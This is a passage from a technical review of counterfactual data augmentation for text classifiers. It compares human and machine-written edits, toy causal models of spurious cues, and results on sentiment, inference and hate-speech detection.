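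In practice, r is hard to estimate. Khashabi and colleagues paid 20 cents per edited question and guessed that a new one would cost about 60. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, measured the time needed to write inference data and found that editing saved none. Professional annotators took three to four minutes to write three sentences for each prompt, one for each label, whether they started from empty boxes or from boxes containing a sentence to edit. This suggests that r is close to 1 for inference, and on that assumption Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying crowd workers for edits. But the tasks were different, because Bowman and colleagues' annotators could delete the supplied sentence and start again, and they did not have to reverse the label of a finished example.

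Film reviews are unusual in that labelled examples cost almost nothing, because people have already written thousands of them and given them star ratings. Each revision, by contrast, cost 65 cents. Kaushik and colleagues had 19,000 ordinary reviews available for training but did not report how models trained on all of them performed on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp data. Their results with training sets of equal size are strong, but they don't show whether the revisions were worth the money.

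### Models learn what the editors changed

Joshi and He offer an explanation for the poor results on inference. Suppose the first sentence of a pair describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza. An editor can make the second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the label changes with the verb while everything else, including the number of children, stays the same. The model may then learn to ignore numbers, which it would have learned to use from ordinary data. A simple linear model predicts the same effect.

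To test this, they sorted the human edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original SNLI pairs and their 700 edited versions, and the baseline was trained on an ordinary sample of the same size. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test edits of each type.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantity words | Negation | Deletions |
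|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.16 | 74.94 | 76.77 | 74.36 | 69.25 | 65.76 |
| Word swaps only | 79.70 | 68.61 | 71.46 | 69.90 | 66.00 | 61.76 |
| Insertions only | 67.83 | 79.30 | 70.53 | 66.31 | 55.00 | 69.75 |
| Phrase replacements only | 77.14 | 76.43 | 75.31 | 71.26 | 66.75 | 70.16 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on other insertions by more than 4 points but lowered it on negation edits from 69.25% to 55.00%. Training on edited data gave worse results than training on ordinary data in 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. Phrase replacements transferred best, probably because this broad category overlaps with the others.

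The same experiment on BoolQ turned out much better. Edited data did worse than ordinary data in only 2 of 12 such cases, and training on word swaps raised accuracy on quantity words from 61.00 to 70.75. A model trained on the edits alone did no better than guessing, so Joshi and He had to mix the edits with ordinary questions. Edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training questions. The ordinary questions may have kept the model from ignoring the features the editors left unchanged.

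If narrow edits are the problem, variety should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and added one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. Collecting more edits was less effective. Augmented data beat ordinary data on MNLI with fewer than about 2,000 examples, but ordinary data overtook it as both sets grew, which fits Huang and colleagues' result at 8,300 pairs. Training on more edited BoolQ data even lowered the F1 score on MultiRC, although Khashabi and colleagues had found higher accuracy on MultiRC with their full edited set. The studies used different measures and mixtures of data, and neither explains the difference.

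When two workers revised the same film review for Kaushik and colleagues, both edited only 25.5 per cent of the positions that either one edited. For the longest reviews, the figure was 16.2 per cent. There are evidently many ways to reverse a review's sentiment, so keeping one revision per review discarded some of this variety.

Some of the remaining errors seem to occur because the edits changed words but left sentence structure alone. The 2023 re-test cites a review that begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa correctly classified it as positive with 99 per cent confidence after training on ordinary reviews, but narrowly classified it as negative after training on augmented data. Classifying it correctly depends on recognising that "but" gives more weight to what follows.

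### Editors can strengthen a cue

Edits weaken the link between a label and a cue that editors leave in place, such as a film's genre, but they can strengthen the link if editors use the cue to change the label. For example, inserting "not" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and negation was already linked to contradiction in SNLI. Joshi and He found that the edits strengthened this link, with contradictions making up a larger share of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence in the augmented data than in the seed data.

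Models learned this cue. On the test with "and false is not true", models trained on augmented data scored 49.6 per cent, compared with 57.5 for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On natural MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but no contradiction, the scores were 55.7 and 63.3. Human editing does not always create this cue. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, annotators largely eliminated the link between negation and contradiction when they edited a copy of the first sentence for all three labels.

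The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and the label "follows". Minimal edits keep most words the same, and among pairs with more than 90 per cent word overlap, the share labelled "follows" was higher in the augmented data. It is unclear whether this made the models worse. On HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow, models trained on either kind of data scored below 10 per cent, which left little room for a difference.

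### Sexism and hate speech

Training on human edits can make a model worse on data from the training source but better on data from elsewhere, most clearly in detecting abusive language. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced some of the ordinary training examples with human edits while keeping the total the same. With the edits, BERT did worse on sentiment, sexism and hate speech in test data from the training source, but better on all three in data from elsewhere. There, its F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.83 to 0.85 for sentiment, from 0.63 to 0.66 for hate speech and from 0.56 to 0.66 for sexism.

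Sen and colleagues also looked at the word weights of a simpler model. When it was trained without edited examples, the words with the largest weights included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. With edited examples, more of these words were emotional words for sentiment, gendered words for sexism and slurs for hate speech. The researchers conclude that the edits reduced reliance on spurious features, but this depends on counting every gendered word as a proper sign of sexism. When they instead used a list of words that predicted the label in a second data source, the edits made much less difference for sentiment and sexism.

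Gendered words, like "not" in inference, often affect the label but do not determine it. One worker changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport", which is no longer sexist. All the sexism edits turned a sexist post into a harmless one, and about 79 per cent of them changed a gendered word in some way. If most of those changes removed the word, as in this example, the training data would link gendered words even more closely with sexism.

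The follow-up study *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) tested for this using tweets that mention gender or a social group, and HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases that includes harmless statements about such groups. Each cell of the table gives BERT's error rate when trained with edits, followed by its error rate when trained on ordinary data.

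| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 43% / 36% | 24% / 44% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 8% / 24% | 13% / 35% |
| Sexism, tweets | 37% / 16% | 33% / 64% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 49% / 32% | 41% / 57% |

In three of the four rows, the model trained with edits caught more harmful posts but also flagged more harmless ones. On the tweets, the improvement outweighed the added false alarms. On the HateCheck sexism cases, the two error rates add up to 90 with edits and 89 without, so the model flagged more posts of both kinds without getting better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A platform that used this model would remove more posts by women describing their own experiences.

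The exception is hate speech on HateCheck, where both error rates fell sharply. The model trained with edits correctly accepted statements like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues suggest that this is because 55 per cent of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words, so the model learned to use the attitude towards a group as well as the mention of it. When they trained on equal numbers of identity-term edits and other edits, such as added negations, false alarms fell without a loss in F1. This result supports Joshi and He's case for varied edits on a different task and for a different kind of error.

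The improvement on other sources also held up in wider tests. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) tested models on up to four outside datasets per task, along with HateCheck. Training with human edits worked better than training with the same amount of ordinary data in nearly every case. False alarms remain a problem for detectors in general. In tests reported in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the widely used Perspective detector correctly flagged 87 hateful posts about gay people but wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones.

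### How researchers use edits now

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models trained on a few thousand examples. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data has received little attention. RoBERTa benefited less than BERT, which suggests that larger models might gain less, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Much of the later work, including *PairCFR* (2024), looks for better ways to train on the pairs or uses machines to write the edits.

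Researchers also still use human edits to test models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) uses Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews and HateCheck to audit four current language models as classifiers.

Large models still rely on spurious cues, and one recent method removes a cue's influence without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input so that only the cue changes, then average the classifier's answers across the versions. Suppose a classifier that identifies surgeons from short biographies gives a probability of 0.9 when the text says "he" and 0.7 when it says "she". The average is 0.8 whichever version the user submits, so the pronoun no longer affects the result. In tests with six language models, the method often came close to fine-tuning on data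 in which the cue and the label were unrelated. However, the user has to know the cue in advance, whereas the workers who rewrote film reviews weakened the link between "horror" and bad reviews without being told to look for it.

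## Why does counterfactual training work in some cases and fail in others?

When workers edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, their edits weakened a cue that nobody had pointed out to them. But models often learned no more from edited inference pairs than from ordinary ones, and the edits even strengthened some cues. A few small mathematical models explain much of this difference. They replace text with a few numbers, so they can't predict a real classifier's accuracy, but they show what an edited dataset needs for counterfactual training to work.

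### Why a model uses a cue that has no effect

If the real cause of a label is in the data, it isn't obvious why a model would use anything else. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to imperfect measurement. In their model, a hidden variable z influences two features, but only the first feature affects the label:

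x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = z + noise, y = x₁ + noise.

For film reviews, x₁ could be the strength of the praise, x₂ the genre, and z something about the film that influences both. The general version has a coefficient on each link. Here every coefficient is 1, and z and each noise term have variance 1.

Least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest average squared error, gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. Once the model knows the praise, the genre adds nothing. But suppose the model sees x₁ only through additional noise with variance s. The weights are then

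w₁ = 3/(3 + 2s) and w₂ = s/(3 + 2s).

The genre is now useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about the part of x₁ that the noise hides. When s is 1, w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 0.2. When s is 3, both are one third. As s grows further, w₁ falls towards zero and w₂ rises towards one half.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to that of measurement error. That would help explain why RoBERTa, which had more pretraining than BERT, benefited less from counterfactual edits.

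An edit changes x₁ but not z or x₂. If an experimenter set x₁ at random, x₂ would no longer correlate with x₁ or with the label, so w₂ would be zero however noisy the measurement was. With s at 3 and the variance of x₁ unchanged, w₁ would be 0.4. Real editors instead write a second version of each review with the opposite sentiment, which Kaushik and colleagues consider close enough to random assignment for the argument to carry over.

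Kaushik and colleagues also consider the case where the label determines the words, because a reviewer has an opinion first and then chooses words to express it. With every coefficient and variance again at 1, the weights are 5/8 and 1/8 even without measurement noise, since the words reveal the opinion only imperfectly. The editor then writes what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. This also breaks the link between genre and label, so the case for editing doesn't depend on which way the causation runs.

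### Adding noise to real text

The model makes a prediction that Kaushik and colleagues could test. Noise on the causal feature should make a classifier rely more on cues and do worse on data from other sources. If x₁ is already noisy, noise on x₂ should have the opposite effect. When s is 3, adding noise of variance 3 to x₂ as well raises w₁ from 0.33 to 0.38 and lowers w₂ from 0.33 to 0.13.

They replaced words in the training texts with random words and then trained classifiers as usual. In one version, they replaced the words that people had edited or highlighted as reasons for the label. In the other, they replaced the rest. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one type. "Elsewhere" means Yelp for the reviews and MNLI for the inference pairs.

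| Classifier and training data | Marked words replaced: same source | Marked words replaced: elsewhere | Other words replaced: same source | Other words replaced: elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, edited reviews | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT, edited reviews | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Support vector machine, highlighted reviews | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
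| Longformer (a model for long texts), highlighted reviews | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |
| BERT, highlighted inference pairs | −19.7 | −22.3 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

The losses from replacing marked words are weak evidence for the theory, because almost any theory predicts that a sentiment classifier will lose accuracy without the words that express sentiment. The last two columns are a better test. Accuracy on other sources rose in only two of the five rows, though in the other three it fell less than accuracy on the original source did. This pattern is consistent with the prediction but doesn't rule out other explanations.

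Another problem with the inference experiment is that it included only pairs with at least ten marked words. Marked words therefore usually outnumbered unmarked ones, and replacing them destroyed more of the text. In the reviews, most words were unmarked.

A comparison with automatic methods supports the theory more strongly. When Kaushik and colleagues used the words that a network attended to, or the words whose gradients showed the most influence on its output, the results no longer followed the predicted pattern. People's edits and highlights therefore seem to contain information about what makes the label correct that these two methods missed.

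A model that relies less on a cue may do no better on new data. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews might fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks. A model that ignored genre would lose useful information on audiobooks.

### Features that editors leave alone

Kaushik and colleagues' model has only one causal feature, so an editor can't miss any. Real text usually has several. Joshi and He analysed what happens when an editor changes only some of them, and later found this problem in natural language inference data.

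In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and each feature is a fixed multiple of y plus noise with a variance of 1. The robust features keep this relation in all data, while the spurious ones lose it in the test data. The squared multiples add up to 1 within each group, so the two groups are equally informative in training and least squares on ordinary data cannot distinguish them. It gives every feature a weight of one third of its multiple, whereas the ideal model gives each robust feature half of its multiple and each spurious feature a weight of zero.

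A complete edit moves all the robust features to values typical of the opposite label. The original and its copy then have the same spurious features but different labels, so those features stop predicting the label and least squares finds the ideal model. If the editor changes only some of the robust features, which account for a share a of the squared multiples, the other robust features stay the same while the label changes. The spurious features do the same, so the model gives no weight to either group.

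Joshi and He measure the error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the ideal model's score on the test data. For ordinary training it is 1/6. For partial edits, their assumptions give

error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The table adds the accuracy that the same assumptions imply.

| Training data | Error | Accuracy on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.17 | 76% |
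| Edits covering a quarter of the robust signal (a = 0.25) | 0.30 | 69% |
| Edits covering half (a = 0.5) | 0.17 | 76% |
| Edits covering four fifths (a = 0.8) | 0.06 | 81% |
| Complete edits (a = 1) | 0 | 84% |

Partial edits are therefore worse than no edits when they cover less than half of the robust signal. Joshi and He give a higher threshold, about 0.77, because their proof treats the edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both depend on the label. Restoring that correlation gives the formula above and a threshold of 0.5. This correction does not change their qualitative conclusion that narrow edits can do harm.

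The threshold also depends on how well the cue predicts the label in the new data. Joshi and He assume that it becomes uninformative. If it instead pointed to the wrong label as strongly as it once pointed to the right one, the ordinary model would be right only half the time, and training on even narrow edits would help. If the cue kept half its strength, the ordinary model would score 86 per cent, higher than even a model trained on complete edits. On data from the training source, the ordinary model would score 92 per cent and the model trained on complete edits 84. The same edited dataset can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on the test data, much as BERT did worse on abusive language from the training source and better on data from elsewhere.

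Coverage may also partly explain why edits worked better for film reviews than for inference. A review often states its opinion several times, and an editor has to change most of those statements to reverse it, whereas changing one word can change the label of an inference pair. Still, two workers revising the same review mostly edited different passages, so many robust features probably went unedited in the reviews too.

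*Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) uses the term "myopia" when a model neglects causal features that were not edited. Its extended version, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, adds constraints to the training objective to counteract this neglect.

A simpler remedy is to mix the edits with ordinary examples. If edited copies make up a share m of the training data, an unedited feature keeps a fraction 1 − 2m of its original covariance with the label, which is zero when half the examples are edits and 80 per cent when a tenth are. Joshi and He tested such a mix on 7,000 inference pairs, replacing a tenth of them with edits of a single type. Training on insertions had sharply lowered accuracy on negation edits when half of the pairs were edits, but with a tenth it left that accuracy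 unchanged at 77.25 per cent. Training on edits was worse than ordinary training in only 5 of the 15 combinations of different edit types, and never by more than 1.5 points.

However, dilution also preserves the model's reliance on spurious cues, since the training data don't distinguish them from unedited robust features. A developer who adds a few edited examples to a large ordinary dataset risks little but shouldn't expect the model to rely much less on spurious cues.

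Other methods change how the model learns from each pair. *PairCFR* adds a contrastive loss, which pulls the model's representations of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. *PairCFR* also describes a method by Teney and colleagues that aligns the model's gradient with the straight line from an original to its edited copy. This trains the model to respond to whatever the editor changed. By Joshi and He's reasoning, that should help against spurious cues but could make the model neglect other robust features even more.

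### How often an edit should change the label

A third model describes how the cues get into the data. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues imagine someone collecting examples from a source in which no single word predicts the label. When a certain word appears with one of the two labels, the collector rejects the example with probability r. The share of the remaining examples with that word that have the other label is

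p = 1/(2 − r).

Suppose 100 reviews contain "amazing", half of them favourable, and the collector rejects half of the unfavourable ones. That leaves 50 favourable and 25 unfavourable, so p is two thirds. Gardner and colleagues claim only that many kinds of human bias produce similar data, not that people really work this way.

Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. If r is 0.1, then p is 52.6 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance in 100 examples but more than five standard errors from 50 per cent in 10,000. Models do learn such weak links. When given a single word as input, ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI, assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability if the word was strongly linked to that label than if it was one of the words least linked to it. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs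 are unnatural. They also suggest that similar links between verbs and prepositions could explain why the parser tested in 2020 so often kept a phrase attached to the same word after an edit.

Whether edits remove the bias depends on how often they change the label. Gardner and colleagues call this rate the edit sensitivity, s, which is unrelated to the measurement noise above. If editors leave a word in place, the share of edited examples containing it that have the favoured label is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. In a dataset with equal numbers of originals and edits, the share is p(1 − s) + s/2. The table shows both for p = 2/3.

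| Edit sensitivity | Edited examples alone | Originals and edits together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the label never changes) | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 1 (the label always changes) | 33% | 50% |

How often edits should change the label depends on whether the original examples stay in the training data. Gardner and colleagues recommend changing it about half the time, which is right when training on the edited examples alone. If every edit changes the label, the edited examples have a bias equal and opposite to that of the originals, and the two biases cancel only when both halves are combined. The word "horror" followed this pattern in the film reviews.

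Gardner and colleagues measured sensitivity in two of the contrast sets from 2020 and found a median across words of 0.43 for BoolQ and 1.0 for film reviews. As the theory predicts, almost none of the words in the edited BoolQ questions had a detectable link with the answer, while the edited film reviews had about as many links as the originals. Adding the originals to each set would reverse the comparison, because the film reviews would then have no bias from unedited words, while BoolQ would keep 57 per cent of it.

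These formulas assume that whether an edit changes the label is independent of which words it changes. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that human edits to text can't realistically meet this assumption, and violating it can create a bias that the original data didn't have. Suppose 100 sentence pairs have the label "follows" and 100 "contradicts", and 10 of each contain "not". Editors reverse all 200 labels, and in 40 cases they turn "follows" into "contradicts" by adding "not". In the original and edited data combined, 60 "contradicts" pairs and 20 "follows" pairs contain "not", so the share of pairs with "not" that are contradictions has risen from 50 to 75 per cent. Human edits to SNLI strengthened the same cue. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise dataset builders to monitor both the sensitivity and the word statistics during editing.

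On the competency view, editors should remove even the link between "amazing" and praise, whereas Eisenstein would start with cues like genre.

Gardner and colleagues also give a reason for editing that doesn't depend on bias. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in only one feature, and random samples rarely contain such pairs. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are about a billion possible inputs, and a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1.4 per cent chance of including a pair of neighbours. Such a sample can't show how often a single change should alter the label. Because learning algorithms tend to favour simple functions, a model trained on it may respond to too few changes. Editing an input to create a neighbour shows directly whether that change should alter the label.

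### When the editor has to guess

In the models so far, the editor knows what to write. But changing only a spurious cue while keeping the label can require a guess about how the original text was produced. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that always making the most likely guess can leave some of the cue's influence in place.

Their example is a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful, which shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers write positively about products they like and negatively about products they dislike. The rest are sarcastic, writing positively about products they dislike and neutrally about products they like.

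An editor has to rewrite a positive-sounding review so that it expresses the opposite opinion. The reviewer was probably sincere, so the editor assumes the reviewer liked the product and writes a negative version. But one in ten such reviews is sarcastic, and its opposite version would be neutral. If the editor always makes the likelier assumption, no pair connects a positive review with a neutral one. The classifier then learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but can still treat neutral ones differently.

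Mouli and colleagues prove that such guessing never imposes more invariance than considering every possible context, and sometimes imposes less. In their example, an input is x = c + 2u, where the cue c is −1 or 1, and u is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The possible inputs are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a model that ignored the cue would have to treat all four alike. An input of 1 can come from c = 1 and u = 0, but it comes twice as often from c = −1 and u = 1. An editor who assumes the likelier origin and reverses the cue therefore always turns 1 into 3 and, by the same reasoning, −1 into −3. As a result, no positive input is ever paired with a negative one in the training data.

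As a remedy, they propose giving editors several plausible contexts or sampling contexts in proportion to their probability. They report no experiments on real text, so they don't show how often guessing causes problems in practice.

Sampling contexts covers the possibilities but can't identify the one that applies to a particular example. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even unlimited data may not help. Suppose each individual has one outcome without a treatment and another with it, and each outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two outcomes might always be equal, or they might always add up to 1. If nobody observes both outcomes for the same individual, the data are identical in either case. Someone whose outcome without treatment is 0.9 would have 0.9 with it in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The safest estimate of the unobserved outcome is 0.5 for everyone,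 whatever their observed outcome. An editor can do better only with information about the individual case that the data don't contain.

### Changing the cause or changing the cue

A designer can break the link between a cause and a cue by changing either one. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) compare these options for images in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*. Confounding is the influence of a hidden common cause on two features. They measure it by how much the probabilities of one feature differ between when the other is observed and when it is set by intervention. In their causal model, this measure equals twice the mutual information between the features, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

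If a dataset contains two handwritten digits in two colours, with both digits and both colours equally common, and each digit appears in its usual colour in 95 per cent of images, the mutual information between digit and colour is 0.71 bits, so the confounding measure is 1.43. Reddy and colleagues prove that the measure falls to zero in images generated by setting the digit, the colour, or both independently. Cutting patches from one image and pasting them into another, a common way to augment image data, doesn't reduce the measure to zero, because each patch still combines a digit's shape with its usual colour.

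Reddy and colleagues prefer to change the digit because that takes one intervention, while changing the cues requires a list of all of them. Text edits that change the true label share this advantage, but it is much easier to achieve with digits, because a digit's shape can count as a single feature, whereas the meaning of a sentence depends on many. Joshi and He's result shows the drawback of changing only some of those features.

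The proof covers only the generated images, but training sets usually include the originals too. If half the images are originals and the other half have digits drawn at random, digit and colour still match in 72.5 per cent of the whole set, and the measure is 0.30. If each original instead has a copy with the other digit and the same colour, the match falls to exactly 50 per cent and the measure falls to zero. Pairing each example with its opposite is therefore better than random intervention in this two-class case.

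In the experiments, the quality of the generated images mattered at least as much as the choice of intervention. One test used digits whose shape, colour and background matched a fixed combination 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training gave 50.1 per cent accuracy on test images without this link. Training on images in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had changed the digit raised accuracy to 73.8 per cent, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best method without generated images. When a conditional GAN, an older type of generator, made the same change, accuracy fell to 41.0 per cent, below the result of ordinary training.

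### Rewriting or reweighting

In Joshi and He's model, changing a known spurious cue while keeping the label has the advantage of leaving every robust feature linked to the label, so training does not lead the classifier to neglect any of them. But giving more weight to examples that go against the link between the cue and the label also breaks that link, and it takes less work. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) analyzes when rewriting examples is worth the extra effort.

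Their main case is a classifier that reads hospital notes. Certain caregivers see more patients with certain conditions, so the classifier may learn a caregiver's writing style instead of the signs of the condition. Rewriting means producing each note in every caregiver's style with the diagnosis unchanged. Reweighting means multiplying each note's contribution to training by

w = P(diagnosis) × P(caregiver) / P(diagnosis and caregiver together).

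With unlimited data, reweighting also finds the best classifier that ignores style. With limited data, it relies heavily on a few notes. Suppose two diagnoses are equally common, and two equally busy caregivers each mostly see a different one. The last column gives the effective sample size, a standard estimate of how many equally weighted notes would be as informative as the reweighted notes.

| Notes with the usual caregiver for the diagnosis | Weight of each such note | Weight of each other note | Effective size of 1,000 notes |
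|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.67 | 2 | 750 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |

In the middle row, 50 notes carry half the total weight. If no unusual notes existed, as in the toy film data with no amazing horror films, reweighting could not help.

Perfect rewrites would avoid this loss. Each of the 1,000 notes would count as a full independent example, but the copies would not raise the total above 1,000, because they add information about style and no new patients. Feder and colleagues prove an upper limit on the classifier's error that is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks with the square root of the number of notes. The second is a penalty for the difference between the generated notes and what the other caregivers would have written, and more data does not reduce it.

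Rewriting is therefore most attractive when the link is strong and data are scarce. In the 95 per cent case, with equal training error and 95 per cent confidence, rewriting 1,000 notes has the lower error limit if the penalty is below about 0.15. With 100,000 notes, the penalty has to be below about 0.013. These limits only bound the error, so reweighting may need more or less data in practice. In Feder and colleagues' simulations, rewriting remained better until the errors in the rewrites were severe.

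Confounding can also cause errors in the rewrites. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading. A generator that imitated this caregiver's notes could treat the readings as part of the style and invent one for a patient whose blood pressure nobody had mentioned. To avoid this, they give the generator other records, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and have it learn from notes on similar patients. This works only if the records include everything that influences both who writes a note and what it contains, and if each caregiver has seen patients of every relevant type.

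## Can machine-written counterfactuals replace human edits?

Paying people to edit training examples is expensive, and a language model can now do it for much less. In several experiments, classifiers trained on machine-written edits did about as well on data from other sources as classifiers trained on human edits, and sometimes better. This is surprising because two research teams checked their machine-written edits by hand and found that 40 to 50 per cent did not have the intended label.

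### How an automatic pipeline can go wrong

*AutoCAD* generates counterfactuals, filters them and trains a classifier on those that remain, all without human help. Like MiCE, it uses a classifier's gradients to find the most influential words, then uses T5 to replace them with text that fits a different label. This first classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on the original data, also labels each edited text, and the pipeline keeps only the edits that receive the intended label.

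A classifier trained on the biased data chooses the words. In inference pairs, its choices matched the words people had highlighted only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.46. As a safeguard, the pipeline edits only examples that the classifier gets right, assuming that it probably used proper evidence there. But the toy film classifier gets every training example right while still penalising horror films.

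In the writing step, T5 may fill in words without using the requested label, because it learns by restoring deleted words and can often guess them from the rest of the sentence. *AutoCAD* therefore adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that T5 gives to an original word when the requested label is wrong for it. The penalty is 0.1 when p is 0.1 and 2.3 when p is 0.9. Adding it raised the share of edits that changed the label from 42 to 69 per cent.

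Checking labels with the same classifier can make the bias worse. The toy classifier gives a score of −1 to both the dreadful romance and the amazing horror film. If the pipeline needs a negative version of the amazing romance, it will accept either, and the amazing horror film will enter the training data wrongly labelled negative. If it needs a positive version of the dreadful horror film, it will reject the amazing horror film, even though the positive label would be correct. Every horror film in the new training set would be labelled negative, as before.

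### From minimal edits to looser ones

Early experiments used style transfer, in which a program rewrites a text to give it the opposite sentiment. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues found that these rewrites were less useful for training than human edits. Three projects from 2022 did better, each for a different reason.

*AutoCAD* relies on quantity, since a program can edit a whole dataset. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) aims for variety, because narrow edits can teach a model to ignore whatever the editors left alone. It searches millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but have a different label, then gives words from them to GPT-3, along with the instructions Kaushik and colleagues wrote for their workers. GPT-3 on its own contradicted "My taxes are $135" by inserting "not", but with the retrieved words it wrote that the taxes were probably over $135.

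About 15 per cent of GPT-3's unaided edits to inference pairs involved negation, compared with 7 per cent of the edits that used retrieved words. The unaided edits lowered accuracy on HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, from 68.2 to 64.4 per cent. The edits that used retrieved words, which were more varied, raised it to 72.6 per cent.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits produce unnatural sentences and sometimes fail to change the label. In one positive review, the writer had "unfortunately" needed to rent a Dreamcast to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy it for the PS2. An earlier program changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. Howard and colleagues keep the things a review mentions, such as the Dreamcast, and use a version of GPT-2 trained only on negative sentences to write new text around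 them. In the new text, the reviewer can't recommend the game for the PS2.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each project used a different classifier and different training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Project and test | No edits | Human edits | Machine edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoCAD*: MNLI | 80.1 | 81.9 | 82.3 |
| *AutoCAD*: human-edited inference pairs | 73.6 | 78.5 | 76.3 |
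| Dixit and colleagues: Twitter | 75.3 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| Dixit and colleagues: SST-2 film reviews | 84.6 | 88.2 | 90.8 |
| Dixit and colleagues: Yelp | 90.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Dixit and colleagues: contrast sets | 81.4 | 86.7 | 84.6 |
| Howard and colleagues: Twitter | 77.9 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
| Howard and colleagues: Yelp | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| Howard and colleagues: Amazon | 90.4 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Howard and colleagues: contrast sets | 86.9 | 92.8 | 90.0 |

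In the last project, machine edits matched or beat human edits on every outside source except Twitter. Human edits did better on all three tests made of edited examples. Shared style may explain part of that advantage, but probably not all of it, because experts wrote the contrast sets and crowd workers wrote the training edits.

The first comparison favours *AutoCAD* because it edited all 20,000 training pairs, while the human edits covered only some of them. Its advantage over human edits on MNLI was also much larger for a small BERT model (69.7 against 66.3) than for the large RoBERTa in the table. On sentiment, simply translating reviews into another language and back gave RoBERTa more than two thirds of AutoCAD's improvement, but it made a large BERT model considerably worse.

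The other two projects used equal numbers of human and machine edits. In the experiment by Dixit and colleagues, the retriever took some of its words from Yelp reviews. This may have helped on the Yelp test, but the largest gains over human edits were on the other two sources. GPT-3 without retrieval averaged 85.5 per cent on the three outside tests, slightly above the 85.1 for human edits, and retrieval raised the average to 87.0. However, the retriever was trained on 1,700 human-edited reviews, so this system still depended on human work.

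Edits can also stray too far from the original. Howard and colleagues compared two versions of each generated review and found that training on the versions closer to the original gave slightly better results on contrast sets and on the Twitter and Amazon test sets. Dropping the requirement to keep the original's subject matter lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary film reviews.

### Why wrong labels did so little harm

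In hand checks, Dixit and colleagues found wrong labels on about 40 per cent of their edits, and Howard and colleagues found that only about half of theirs had changed the sentiment. Such data can still help. Suppose every original has one copy with the opposite label, and the copies keep the spurious cue. The cue then appears equally often with each label, even if a share q of the copies still express the original sentiment. These errors do weaken the useful signal, because the words that express sentiment keep only a fraction 1 − q of their original covariance with the label, or 60 per cent when q is 0.4.

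This works only if the errors are unrelated to the cue. The toy classifier's errors depend on the cue, since it accepts an amazing horror film as negative because it is a horror film. A developer should therefore check which edits are mislabeled as well as how many.

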